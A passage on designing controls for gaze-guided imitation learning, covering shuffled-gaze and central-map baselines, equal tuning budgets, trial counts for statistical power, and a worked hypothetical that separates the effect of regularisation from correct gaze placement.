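$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[KL(g \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathbb{E}[g]$$

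In driving, the average gaze map is mostly a blob around the vanishing point, so shuffled gaze and a central map will often give similar results. The important test is whether gaze from the correct frame beats both.

Each version needs the same amount of tuning. If the researchers try seven weights for human gaze, they should also try seven for shuffled gaze, and choose the weight for each version using games or routes left out of the final test. They would need about 1,300 trials per version, as well as several training runs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when success is around 70%. That many trials would be hard to run on a real robot but manageable in a simulator.

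Finally, the demonstrators should be able to see the spurious cue during recording, as in the harder version of the Atari test. Suppose redrawing the cue then changes 300 actions in 1,000 for plain cloning, 200 for shuffled gaze and 80 for real gaze. Real gaze avoids 220 changes, while shuffled gaze avoids 100. Regularisation and the typical shape of the gaze maps therefore account for 100 of the 220, and looking at the right place at the right time accounts for the other 120.
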